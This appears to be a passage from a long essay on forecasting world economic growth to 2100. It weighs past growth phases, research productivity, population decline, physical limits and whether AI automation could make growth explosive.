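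Erdil also proposed comparing the two kinds of model by asking, at any date, how likely world output is to grow more than eightfold over the next period as long as its most recent doubling. Erdil expected a phase model to do better on this question and counted two occasions when output did grow that fast, one around each transition. A defender of continuous acceleration counted at most one, and thought even that relied on guesses about ancient populations. So few cases give little basis for choosing between the models.

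In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) raise a broader objection, that disagreements about whether AI will transform society are often disagreements about how history works. They give the example of the historian Henry Adams, who in 1909 used the doubling of coal extraction to predict that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Sceptics have made similar mistakes. Theodore Modis, who argues that growth normally follows an S-shaped curve and levels off, fitted such a curve to early internet use and predicted that use would stop growing at about 72% of people. In the United States it is now around 92%.

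Fisher and Severini object mainly that fitting a single curve treats very different events as instances of one process. A levelling curve makes sense for a population of animals on an island, which has a natural maximum, but world history has no such obvious structure, and a model that imposes one assumes what it is supposed to explain. They also note that people who study very long-term change often use phrases like "phases of history", that mainstream academics rarely do, and that the subject has no agreed method.

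This applies to the phase count, since the formula treats the spread of farming and the industrial revolution as two draws from one distribution. Even Hanson conceded in IEEE Spectrum that the theory is not as testable as one in physics. But Fisher and Severini mainly criticize people who call transformative AI inevitable, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil. They accept that a more cautious, probabilistic argument is possible, and a 20% chance is far from a claim of inevitability. They also blame universities for dismissing questions about long-term change, which left people outside academia to work on them without much expert criticism.

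One could still refuse to give any estimate, as the philosopher Elliott Sober does with Gott's rule. He advises people without data to go and get some. Monton and Kierland point out that this is little help when data are hard to obtain. No amount of research will produce a third completed growth phase this decade. Without an estimate based on past phases, there is nothing to check forecasts against if they are drawn only from the details of current AI, and a persuasive story about new technology can seem more certain than it should.

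### Which estimates survive?

Under the phase account, most of the choices give a probability of about 10% to 30% that the industrial era ends by 2100. The estimate stays in this range with different lists of phases, either completed phase alone, a shorter foraging phase, Gott's rule in doublings, or alternative priors for the exponential model. Measuring in years or total output gives far more extreme results, but both units fit the three phases badly. The heavy-tailed distribution also falls outside the range, at 5% to 7%, as does the bell curve, at 49% to 60%. The bell curve now deserves less trust, because the resemblance between past phases that it relies on may come from an arbitrary starting date for foraging.

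All these calculations assume that a faster phase is possible. Hanson's own figures suggest that the series can't continue for long. Even if the economy doubled only every two years in the next phase, a phase of 20 doublings would be over in 40 years, and Hanson thought the economy would very probably reach physical limits within a few decades of such a transition. If at most one or two faster phases remain, there may also be none. Someone who thinks none is as likely as at least one would halve the range, to 5–15%.

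## Could the phase end in slower growth instead?

Growth could slow simply because present trends in population and research continue, whereas a faster phase would need something new, such as machines that can replace workers. In two quite different models of productivity, growth in output per hour at the frontier falls below 1% a year well before 2100. If the chance of a transition depends on how often the economy doubles, a slowdown of that size would also make a faster phase less likely this century.

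### Why steady growth needs more and more researchers

The main theory behind a fade is semi-endogenous growth. It starts from a piece of accounting that Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, write as

economic growth = research productivity × number of researchers

An idea, in this accounting, is anything that raises productivity by a given percentage, so a steady flow of ideas produces exponential growth. If each researcher always found ideas at the same rate, a fixed number of researchers could keep growth steady forever. Semi-endogenous models assume that each percentage gain takes more work than the last. The economist Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, gives the core equation. In the notation of Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, it is

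growth rate of A = α·N^λ·A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, N is the number of people producing ideas, and α is a constant. If λ is below 1, researchers partly duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles progress. β determines how quickly ideas get harder to find, as in Kremer's model. If β = 3, the same research effort produces an eighth as much progress each time technology doubles.

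For growth to stay constant, the right-hand side must stay constant, so N^λ has to grow as fast as A^β. If the research workforce grows at a rate n, technology therefore settles into growth of

λ·n/β

With λ = 1 and β = 3, a workforce that grows by 3% a year sustains 1% growth in technology. If the workforce stops growing, technology still improves, but more and more slowly.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

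Bloom and colleagues measured American research effort by dividing spending on research and other intellectual property by the earnings of college-educated men. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, or 4.3% a year, while productivity growth fell by a little under half. Productivity growth per researcher therefore fell by a factor of 41.

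National totals could be misleading, because researchers may be spreading out over a growing number of products while remaining as productive as ever on each one. Bloom and colleagues also studied single products. Doubling the density of computer chips every two years took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by 6.8% a year. It fell by about 5% a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for treatments of cancer and heart disease. In data on individual firms, it fell in more than 85% of cases.

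*Draft for comment*, an essay on the Progress Forum, points out that none of this implies stagnation by itself. Ideas got harder to find throughout the twentieth century, but growth continued because research effort kept rising. But effort can't keep rising in the same way. The American population grew less than threefold over those decades, so most of the 23-fold increase in effort came from devoting a larger share of people and money to research, and that share can't grow indefinitely. More countries can start doing frontier research, which may help for decades, but eventually the research workforce can grow only as fast as the population.

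Davidson thinks there is about a 75% chance that population growth ultimately explains the steady growth of the recent past. He also considers a rival model by the economist Pietro Peretto, in which growth stays exponential because new firms keep appearing and spread research more thinly. That model requires the number of firms to grow faster than the population, but a few large firms dominate many industries.

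### What happens when the population stops growing?

World population will probably peak this century. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the chance at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. In the UN's central projection, reported in Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024), population rises from 8.2 billion in 2024 to 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then falls to 10.2 billion by 2100. Growth from 2024 to 2100 averages only 0.3% a year. The population of China, which has supplied many of the world's new researchers, is projected to fall from 1.4 billion to 633 million by 2100, according to the Los Angeles Times' *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024).

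World population may peak much sooner. *Terra Incognita*, published in August 2026 by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, projects a peak of 9 billion in 2056. A Chinese news report, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), gives their estimate of world fertility in 2026 as about 2.2 children per woman or lower, close to the level that keeps a population constant and perhaps already below it. They found fertility falling in 219 countries and territories, with no clear sign of it stabilising in any. High fertility in poorer countries used to offset low fertility in rich ones, but it is now falling quickly too.

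Jones worked out what a permanent decline would do. Suppose technology is now growing at a rate g₀ and the population shrinks at a rate η. Technology then approaches a ceiling, which as a multiple of its present level is

(1 + β·g₀/(λ·η))^(1/β)

With g₀ and η both at 1% a year, and values of β and λ that fit the evidence from Bloom and colleagues, income per person levels off at 1.6 to 1.9 times its present level. Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet". Even if ideas did not get harder to find (β = 0), income would level off at about 2.7 times its present level, because fewer and fewer people would be looking for them.

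Jones reports that technology takes 85 to 133 years to get halfway to its ceiling. The formula gives those figures when the population falls by 0.5% a year, and about 50 to 75 years when it falls by 1% a year.

The same equation gives a rough forecast for 2100. The table assumes that technology is now growing by 1% a year, that β = 3 and λ = 1, and that the research workforce changes at a constant rate from 2026.

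| Yearly change in research workforce | Growth of technology in 2100 | Technology in 2100, relative to now |
|---|---|---|
| +3% | 1.0% | 2.1 times |
| +1% | 0.5% | 1.6 times |
| 0 | 0.3% | 1.5 times |
| −0.5% | 0.24% | 1.4 times |
| −1% | 0.19% | 1.4 times |

Most of the slowdown appears as soon as research stops expanding, and whether the workforce then shrinks makes little difference before 2100. Growth this century therefore depends less on when the population peaks than on how long the share of people doing research can keep rising.

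Jones says that these results are not a forecast. AI might take over enough of the work of finding ideas to keep growth going, or groups with many children might become a larger share of the population. But living standards would fall if people lost knowledge as well as ceasing to add to it, as happened when some earlier civilizations declined.

In a version of the model where families choose how many children to have, policies that encourage more births return a society to steady growth only if they start early enough. If the society waits too long, even the best policy available does not restore steady growth.

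### Is growth additive?

Another reason to expect a fade comes from productivity data alone, with no theory of research behind it. Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, ask whether productivity rises by constant percentages or by constant amounts. They use total factor productivity (TFP), the output that an economy gets from a given quantity of labour and capital. Their two models, leaving out random shocks, are

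exponential: next year's TFP = this year's TFP × (1 + g)

additive: next year's TFP = this year's TFP + b

If American TFP in 1947 is set to 1, it has risen by about 0.025 a year since then. That was growth of 2.5% a year at first, but only 1.25% after 40 years, when TFP had doubled, and about 1% after 60 years. The additive model predicts that productivity growth will slow in this way, although economists have long puzzled over why it slowed after the 1970s.

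To compare the models, Callum Jones and colleagues used American data from 1890 to 2022, leaving out 1942 to 1946. They let both g and b drift over time. At each date, each model forecast TFP ten years ahead and was scored on the probability it had given to the actual result. They initially gave the exponential model a 90% probability. Until about 1960, the data did not clearly favor either model. From the 1970s, they favored the additive model, whose probability stayed close to 100% except for a dip in the 2000s. Its typical ten-year forecast error was about a third smaller than the exponential model's.

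The pattern also holds outside the United States. The additive model made smaller errors than the exponential model in 22 of the 23 countries with data since 1950. It fits South Korea and Taiwan even during their economic "miracles", though the result for China is unclear. Professional forecasters seem to agree implicitly, since their ten-year productivity forecasts are much closer to the additive model's than to the exponential model's.

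A probability near 100% is too high, because it comes from comparing only two models. Callum Jones and colleagues accept that a curve between a straight line and an exponential might fit as well, and semi-endogenous growth can produce such curves. Successive ten-year forecasts also overlap by nine years, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of non-overlapping forecasts would. Jones and colleagues partly allow for this overlap by reducing the weight of the scores to a quarter.

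If the straight line continues, TFP growth would fall from about 0.84% a year in 2026 to 0.52% in 2100. Output per hour grows faster than TFP because better technology makes it worthwhile to add machines. If capital earns a third of income, output per hour grows about one and a half times as fast as TFP, so its growth would fall from roughly 1.3% to 0.8% a year. By 2100 an hour of work would produce about twice as much as it does now, compared with more than four times as much if growth were 2% a year.

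The best reason to doubt a forecast of slower growth is that American income per person has followed a 2% growth trend for 150 years. Income per person can keep growing at that rate for a while as productivity slows, if a larger share of people work or each worker has more machines. Neither can keep rising indefinitely, but the long trend still deserves some weight.

The straight line also has breaks. Around the 1930s the yearly gain in American TFP more than tripled, and the productivity frontier seems to have had earlier breaks near 1650 and 1830. Extending the line to 2100 therefore assumes 170 years without another break, although the previous two intervals between breaks lasted 180 and 100 years. If the 1930s jump happened again today, TFP growth would rise to about 3% a year, which would be remarkably fast but far from explosive, and then begin to fade again.

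The additive result also bears on whether ideas are getting harder to find. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a comment on the work of Bloom and colleagues, questions whether constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. If ideas naturally add constant amounts, part of the 41-fold fall in research productivity comes from measuring progress in percentages. But most of the fall would remain, because if the yearly gain stayed the same while research effort rose 23-fold, the gain per researcher fell 23-fold. So even additive growth has depended on a growing research workforce, and it might slow further without one.

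Economists as a group expect less of a slowdown. In a survey that Davidson cites, their average forecast for growth in world income per person up to 2100 was 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. If we treat that as a bell curve, the chance of growth below 1% is about one in six. The participants rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10. Given the evidence on research and population, I think the chance of growth that slow without transformative AI is higher than one in six.

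### Limits of matter and energy

Physical limits are a separate argument that growth at the present rate must end. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, calculates that if the world economy kept growing by 2% a year, it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size after 8,200 years. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time. Each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

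Some readers objected that economic value can grow without using more matter. An email does the work of a letter with far less material, and people might keep finding better ways to use the same atoms. Karnofsky replies in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* with deliberately extravagant assumptions. Suppose that one second of a person's life could be worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, that every second of a year could be that good, and that every atom in the galaxy could be a person living such a year. At 2% annual growth, the economy would reach that level of value in about 9,150 years. Another 1,200 years of that growth would require each of those lives to be some 20 billion times better still.

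Karnofsky does not call this argument a proof. It assumes that growth means more of what people value, whereas measured output depends on prices and might keep rising for other reasons. But it puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects 2% growth to last ten thousand years, since the trend is only about two centuries old.

Energy sets closer limits, because using it always produces heat. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate when growing demand would reach several of them. If energy use grows at a rate r, it reaches a limit after

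t = k/r

where, for a limit on yearly use, k is the natural logarithm of that limit divided by present use. For a finite stock of fuel, k also depends slightly on r. The table gives the number of years to each limit.

| Limit | 1% growth | 3% growth | 15% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy use equals all sunlight reaching the Earth | 910 | 303 | 61 |
| Waste heat raises the Earth's surface to boiling point | 1,000 | 333 | 67 |
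| Fusion uses up the deuterium in the oceans | 1,930 | 680 | 147 |
| Energy use equals the Sun's entire output | 3,060 | 1,020 | 204 |

Waste heat would cause serious harm long before the oceans boiled. By a similar calculation, heat from fusion or other non-solar sources would warm the surface by 3°C after about 180 years of 3% growth.

The 15% column assumes that all the world's energy use grows from the start at the recent rate for data-centre electricity use, though AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. In a simulation where AI's demand grows by 15% a year and other demand by 2%, Nachtrieb and Smith find that solar panels cover the Earth's surface around 2100 and deuterium runs out around 2200. They note that rising energy prices or more efficient computing could slow demand growth well before then.

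None of these limits matters much before 2100 unless growth accelerates first. Even if energy use rose ninefold with output by 2100, as it might at 3% growth, it would equal only about 0.1% of the sunlight reaching the Earth. Karnofsky's limit is some 234 doublings away, and Erdil's model gives only a 1% chance that the industrial phase lasts that long. An economy that doubled every year would reach Karnofsky's limit within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month within 20.

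Other resources may run short sooner. *The outer limits* (2022) reports the physicist Thomas Murphy's view that the present course cannot continue much longer, though he does not claim to be certain of a crisis this century. Whether he is right depends on particular resources and how easily people can replace them, so calculations about atoms and sunlight cannot settle the question.

### What would a slowdown do to the odds of transformative AI?

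Slower growth would leave fewer researchers to improve AI and less money for computers. For example, if the number of chip researchers had stopped growing, and progress had become harder at the rate Bloom and colleagues found, the growth rate of chip density would have halved in about 15 years. But AI uses a small share of the world's researchers and capital, so it could keep expanding for a long time by drawing them from other fields, even in a stagnant economy.

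A slowdown affects estimates based on past phases more directly, because it leaves fewer doublings before 2100. The table applies Erdil's formula to four growth paths. The last two combine frontier output per hour with the UN's population projection and assume that average hours worked and the gap between rich and poor countries stay the same.

| Growth path | World output in 2100, relative to now | Doublings | Chance of a transition by 2100 |
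|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 9 times | 3.2 | 20% |
| 2% a year | 4.3 times | 2.1 | 14% |
| Additive productivity | 2.5 times | 1.3 | 9% |
| Research workforce stops growing now | 2.2 times | 1.1 | 8% |

Catch-up growth would raise the last two figures. If poorer countries closed enough of the gap to double average world income relative to the frontier, this would add one doubling and raise the chances to between 14% and 16%. Fading growth at the frontier therefore lowers the estimate by a few percentage points if catch-up continues, and roughly halves it if catch-up stops.

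These reductions depend on counting the chance of a transition per doubling, and they matter little to anyone who expects transformative AI soon. With a constant research workforce, the growth rate of technology takes about 33 years to halve, so a slowdown would mainly reduce the chance of a transition in the second half of the century.

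## Could AI end the phase by making growth much faster?

Growth theory is fairly clear that if machines could do nearly all the work that people do, including research, output would probably grow many times faster than it does now. The lengths of past phases can't show whether a given technology could speed up growth. Economists disagree mainly about how soon machines will take over the last essential tasks. In the leading sceptical model, growth reaches nearly 10% a year by 2040 if machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as computers have, but only about 2.5% by 2075 if past trends continue.

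### The loop between output, people and ideas

Kremer explained early growth by a loop in which a larger economy fed more people, whose ideas made the economy larger still. The loop worked because people were an accumulable input, meaning that production needed them and extra output led to more of them.

Economic growth stopped driving population growth when families no longer responded to higher incomes by having more children. Davidson dates this demographic transition to about 1880, while Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put it around 1900. (Erdil also wrote the Metaculus essay.) From then on, extra output in the richest countries mostly raised income per person, so a larger economy no longer produced a larger population from which to draw researchers. Poorer countries later went through the same change.

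AI could restore the loop. A company can't use extra earnings to create more adult workers, but it can buy more computers and run more copies of an AI system. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) describes Davidson's new loop as more ideas leading to more AI systems, which lead to more ideas. This loop could run much faster than the old one. Human populations have rarely grown by more than about 3% a year, whereas the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to Davidson, Halperin and colleagues in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*.

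Erdil and Besiroglu find some support for this theory in the historical record. World growth stopped rising around the time that population growth slowed, and the fastest long-run growth in output was close to the fastest growth in population. They accept that better institutions may explain more of economic history than population does. In that case, adding AI workers would raise growth less than the theory predicts.

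### Why returns above one make growth accelerate

Economists often describe production with the equation

Y = A·K^a·L^(1−a)

where Y is output, A is technology, K is capital (machines and buildings), L is labour, and a is about one third. Doubling capital alone multiplies output by 2^(1/3), or 1.26. Each round of investment therefore adds proportionally less than the last, and saving can't keep growth going by itself. But if investment could also produce AI workers as capable as people, it could double K and L together, which would double output.

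Research strengthens the effect. If researchers don't duplicate each other's work, the semi-endogenous equation for technology implies

A ∝ R^(1/β)

where R is all the research done so far, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With the American estimate of 3.1 for β, doubling R raises technology by 25%. Doubling capital, AI workers and accumulated research together would therefore multiply output by 2 × 1.25, or 2.5. Since 2.5 is about 2^1.32, economists say that the returns to accumulable inputs are 1.32.

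Now suppose that society reinvests a constant share of its output. If X is the quantity of accumulable inputs and c is the returns to them, then

growth rate of X ∝ X^c / X = X^(c−1)

This is the equation for hyperbolic growth again, with c − 1 as the scale effect. Growth therefore speeds up if c is above one and slows if c is below one. Each economy in the table starts at 3% output growth.

| Returns to accumulable inputs | Effect on output of doubling them | Growth after 1 doubling of inputs | After 5 doublings | After 10 doublings |
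|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 1.6 times | 2.4% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 2 times | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 1.32 | 2.5 times | 3.7% | 9.1% | 28% |

In the first row, the human workforce is fixed but money can buy any amount of research. The returns then sum to 0.33 + 0.32 = 0.65, and growth still fades without AI workers.

The last row shows why growth could accelerate, but not why it would this century. An economy with returns of 1.32 would take about 120 years to go from 3% growth to 30%. To cause explosive growth sooner, AI must also raise the growth rate sharply at the start, for example because people can build AI workers much faster than the economy now grows.

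### Three reasons to expect an explosion

Erdil and Besiroglu make three arguments for explosive growth. They begin with increasing returns. In the notation used here, growth accelerates if

λ/β + a > 1

where a is now the combined exponent on capital and AI workers, and λ allows for duplicated research. Since λ/β is about 0.32, a only has to exceed 0.68. Doubling every machine and AI worker would then need to raise output by just 60%. Shortages of land or other fixed inputs could therefore absorb much of the gain without stopping the acceleration.

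Their next argument doesn't need any technological progress. If AI workers are cheap enough, building more of them is enough to produce rapid growth. In their model, output grows by at least 30% a year when

cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that society invests. To estimate the cost, they assume that the human brain performs about 10^15 calculations a second and that AI software could match its efficiency. At the hardware prices they used, enough computing power to replace one worker costs about $15,000. The condition then holds if society invests 20% of its output, which is a normal rate in Western countries and low by East Asian standards.

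The result depends heavily on that cost. If an AI worker cost $150,000 instead, investing 20% of output would produce growth of only about 6% a year. The estimate covers computing but not robot bodies, and it assumes that equipment wears out much more slowly than 30% a year, which may be too optimistic for AI chips. Delays of a few years between investment and use make little difference.

In 2001, Hanson reached a similar conclusion with a simple model. As Erdil and Besiroglu describe it, expensive machines first take the jobs where they have the greatest advantage, and later take most other jobs. Growth then rises from 4.3% a year to about the rate at which computing capacity improves, which Hanson took to be 40%.

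Finally, automating many tasks in a short time could cause a temporary surge in growth. If automation raised output tenfold over eight years, growth would average 33% a year during that period. This would count as explosive growth even if growth then returned to normal, though not necessarily as a new growth phase.

Erdil and Besiroglu also consider nine counterarguments, including regulation, shortages of inputs whose supply can't grow quickly, the difficulty of making AI do what its users want, and a preference for goods and services provided by people. They find none decisive. Regulation could prevent an explosion, but probably only if governments coordinated worldwide for a long time, while the cost of training AI kept falling and the rewards for using it kept growing. They fairly ask critics to estimate how much growth a given bottleneck would still allow, which few do, but such estimates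 would not make the forecast of 30% growth reliable. They acknowledge that they are applying growth models far outside tested conditions, and they put the chance of explosive growth this century at only about even.

### Automating production, research or both

Trammell and Korinek review what growth theory predicts if AI transforms production long before research, or the other way round. The main condition for growth to stop being constant is that AI raises the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour sufficiently above one. This elasticity measures how easily one can replace the other. It is now at or below one, so a shortage of workers limits output however many machines there are.

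The simplest example is an economy where machines can do any job:

Y = A·K + B·L

Here A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Even if A never improves, the number of machines grows exponentially. If A improves, the growth rate rises, so the number of machines might double in one year and triple in the next. Automating production is therefore enough to raise growth dramatically, even if people still do all the research.

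Natural resources would slow this growth, but not necessarily by much. If resources earn 5% of income and machines earn the rest, long-run growth is the growth rate of technology divided by 0.05. With technology improving by 1% a year, output would grow by 20% a year, compared with 1.5% when capital earns a third of income. Growth of 20% would pass the Metaculus essay's 10% threshold for a new phase but fall short of 30%. Resources would eventually stop growth if nothing could replace them, but their share of income is below 5% and shows no clear sign of rising.

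Full automation might also arrive without any sudden advance in AI. If a robot that can do any job is possible, even at a very high cost, rising wages will eventually make it profitable. This is a good argument that a faster phase will come one day if wages keep growing, but not that it will come by any particular date. If productivity growth fades as the previous section suggests, wages might only double by 2100, and a robot that costs ten times too much today would still be too expensive.

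Automating research alone has a less certain effect. With λ/β at one third, a research workforce that grows by 1% a year sustains technology growth of 0.33% a year. If capital could replace people in research but not in production, technology growth would rise to only 0.5%. Automating research could still give growth a large temporary boost. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the specialised AI chips in use in early 2026 could support about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain. That is about as many researchers as the world has now, and this capacity has been doubling roughly every ten months.

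AI researchers may also be more productive than the average human researcher. As laboratories expand, they could copy the most capable system instead of recruiting less able people, which might raise λ/β to about 0.6. Larger AI systems might consider more combinations of ideas at once than a human brain can.

On the other hand, some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and some knowledge comes only from using a technology in the real world. Companies might also have little reason to pay for inventions if they came too quickly, because an inventor earns money only until somebody invents something better.

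These limits matter less when AI automates both production and research. More output funds more machines and research, which raise output again. The condition for accelerating growth, λ/β + a > 1, is the one Erdil and Besiroglu use, and full automation meets it comfortably.

### Could automated AI research start the explosion?

Research on AI may have much better returns than research in the economy as a whole. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites estimates that AI software doubles in efficiency 1.2 to 1.9 times whenever total research effort doubles. The equivalent figure for the American economy is 0.32. A figure above one means that a fully automated research programme could speed itself up. If the estimates continued to hold and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster than it is now within about a year and a half.

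*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists shortages that could hinder an AI-driven acceleration: training data, computing power for experiments and training, and human judgement about which ideas to pursue. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes efficiency, which lets more AI researchers run on the same computers, from capability, which lets them do more kinds of research. If efficiency improves quickly but capability doesn't, human researchers become the bottleneck and progress slows. Better capability alone can't sustain an acceleration either, because there would be too few AI researchers to keep up as ideas got harder to find.

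Faster AI progress also differs from faster economic growth. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) connects the two in a model where research in each sector raises productivity in others. Better AI speeds up work on software and chips, while higher output pays for more computers and research. Growth in the model becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the effect of ideas getting harder to find.

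In their model, this happens once AI does 13% of the tasks that people now do in every sector, and 8% is enough to double long-run growth. In the simpler model above, the threshold is about two thirds of tasks. The threshold is lower in their model because of software and chips, where research has yielded much larger gains than elsewhere. Automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much towards an explosion as automating one in final goods production. In one simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere makes output infinite within six years.

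These thresholds assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly one, so that enough progress on some tasks can always make up for slow progress on others. Davidson and colleagues call this a simplification and consider bottlenecks important. They also note that it might take many decades for growth to explode in an economy just past the threshold. The 13% figure is therefore not a forecast, but an estimate of how little automation would be needed if bottlenecks didn't matter.

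Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* questions the focus on research for a different reason. A researcher's job includes long projects, practical work and coordination as well as reasoning. By the time AI can do all of this, it should be able to do most other jobs too. Replacing workers throughout the economy would then create more value than replacing researchers alone.

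### Why a few hard tasks could hold back the rest

Aghion, Jones and Jones make the main opposing argument. They conclude that growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve," building on William Baumol's idea of cost disease. When some activities become much more productive, the economy spends a growing share of its income on the activities that don't, and these come to determine overall growth.

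*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) developed this into a model of the effects of AI. In the model, output requires many tasks, each of which people or machines can do. Firms automate a task once machines can do it as cheaply as people, so the switch itself brings no gain. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving faster than people.

The tasks combine according to

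Y^(−p) = y₁^(−p) + y₂^(−p) + …, where p = (1 − σ)/σ

Each y is the output of one task, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. When σ is below one, total output can't exceed the output of the scarcest task, which they call a weak link.

The equation also shows how much output would rise if one task became free and unlimited. In a competitive economy, a task's share of income, s, equals its share of the sum on the right-hand side. When y₁ becomes infinite, y₁^(−p) falls to zero, which leaves

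new Y^(−p) = (1 − s) × old Y^(−p)

Solving for output gives

new Y / old Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

If σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3 gives an exponent of 0.43 and a smaller gain.

| Work that becomes free | Share of income | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.005 times | 1.009 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
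| Half of all work done by people | one third | 1.11 times | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Half of all inputs | one half | 1.19 times | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| Nearly everything | 95% | 2.1 times | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti use the second row for cognitive work, assuming that such work earns half of all labour income. Conversable Economist's summary of Jones's later essay gives the same 19% gain for automating half of all inputs, which matches the formula at an elasticity of 0.2.

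The formula behind these gains assumes that workers and machines no longer needed for the free task don't move to other work. If they did, and were just as productive there, the exponent would be 1/(1 − σ). At σ = 0.3, making a third of the economy's work free would then raise output by 78% instead of 19%. The full model does let people move to the remaining tasks. But a one-off gain of 78% is far from explosive growth, so the basic point about weak links still holds.

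The elasticity is harder to settle. Jones and Tonetti rely on studies of how easily capital replaces labour, whose average estimates range from about 0.3 to 0.7. They treat these as upper limits because the estimates include the effect of automating new tasks. They also note that computers' share of business income fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3% recently, even though computing power soared. One would expect this fall if more computing can't make up for a shortage of other things.

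The shift to remote work during the COVID-19 pandemic provides a different kind of evidence. *Comment on Barnett 2025* discusses an estimate that about 34% of tasks can be done remotely. If AI multiplied the remote workforce by a thousand, output would rise 300-fold if the elasticity of substitution between remote and physical work were 10, but only 1.5-fold to 3-fold if it were 0.5. But people who moved their meetings online were still doing the work, so the pandemic is weak evidence of how well an economy would manage with vastly more remote work and no more physical work.

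### From past automation to future growth

To find out how much automation has mattered so far, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each sector and estimate how automated each task was in each decade. By this measure, machines did 33% of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year they took over nearly 2% of the tasks that people still did.

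Jones and Tonetti combine these estimates with official data and calculate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performed. In the computer industry the gap was 9.5 points. If automation had stopped in 1950, the private sector would have lost at least 87% of its later growth in total factor productivity. Machines would have kept improving at the tasks already automated, but the tasks still done by people would have limited output.

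The estimates depend heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If the true rate of automation was half the estimate, the minimum gap for private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The gap also shrank between drafts, from five points or more in an earlier abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) to about three in the March draft.

Still, the broad pattern does not fit well with an elasticity of one. If the elasticity were one and all tasks were equally important, capital's share of income would have risen as quickly as the share of tasks that machines do. Instead, capital's share rose only from 35% to 42% while machines' share of tasks more than doubled. New tasks for people might explain part of the difference, but this history is a good reason to doubt that automating another 13% of tasks would cause explosive growth.

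To model future growth, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop in which new ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks in production and research, which leads to more ideas. In one setting of the model, machines keep improving as fast as they have in private business, and in the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Charles Jones's February and May slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* give results from other versions.

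| Version (2026) | If past trends continue: income above its old trend in 2040 | In 2060 | If all machines improve like computers: growth in 2030 | In 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 4% | 19% | not modelled | not modelled |
| March | 3% | 13% | 6.1% | 9.6% |
| May | 4% | 15% | 7.3% | 13% |

If past trends continue, growth accelerates so slowly that the next 75 years look almost the same whether or not people eventually automate everything. In *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of the economists' February talk, Balsinde (2026) writes that full automation on those trends would make income infinite in about two centuries. In the fast case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

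The model measures its feedback with a number, Φ, that works like the returns to accumulable inputs. Growth explodes if Φ is above one. Otherwise long-run growth is

Φ·n / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth. Φ is about 2 in the fast case and 0.95 if past trends continue, just below the threshold. With population growing by 1% a year, as Jones and Tonetti assume, a Φ of 0.95 gives long-run growth of 19% a year, though the economy would take centuries to get there. With the 0.3% average population growth that the UN projects up to 2100, it gives less than 6%, and with a constant population it gives none.

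The fast case starts with growth that is too high, at more than 4% a year, about twice the actual American rate for income per person. It shows what would happen if every industry improved like computing, which has not been happening. Jones and Tonetti consider the two cases extremes and expect something in between.

### Are the last tasks really so slow to automate?

A critic on the blog Bayesian Investor accepts most of the model but expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. The critic argues that the elasticity stops mattering once no weak link needs human labour, so the forecast depends on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti infer that speed from data that end between 2017 and 2023, before general-purpose AI could have had much effect. Their examples of tasks that may need people for decades include rewiring a renovated building, teaching kindergarten and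 helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. The critic expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any such task that growth requires.

The critic is right that the forecast depends on machines taking over every essential task. Both sides' models give explosive growth if that happens, and even Jones and Tonetti's fast case produces it this century. The 2030 date is much less certain, because it assumes that rapid progress on mental tasks will carry over to physical ones and that only ordinary engineering problems stand in the way of capable robots. Jones's slides cite self-driving cars as a warning, since they are still spreading more than 20 years after a famous robot-car race in 2005.

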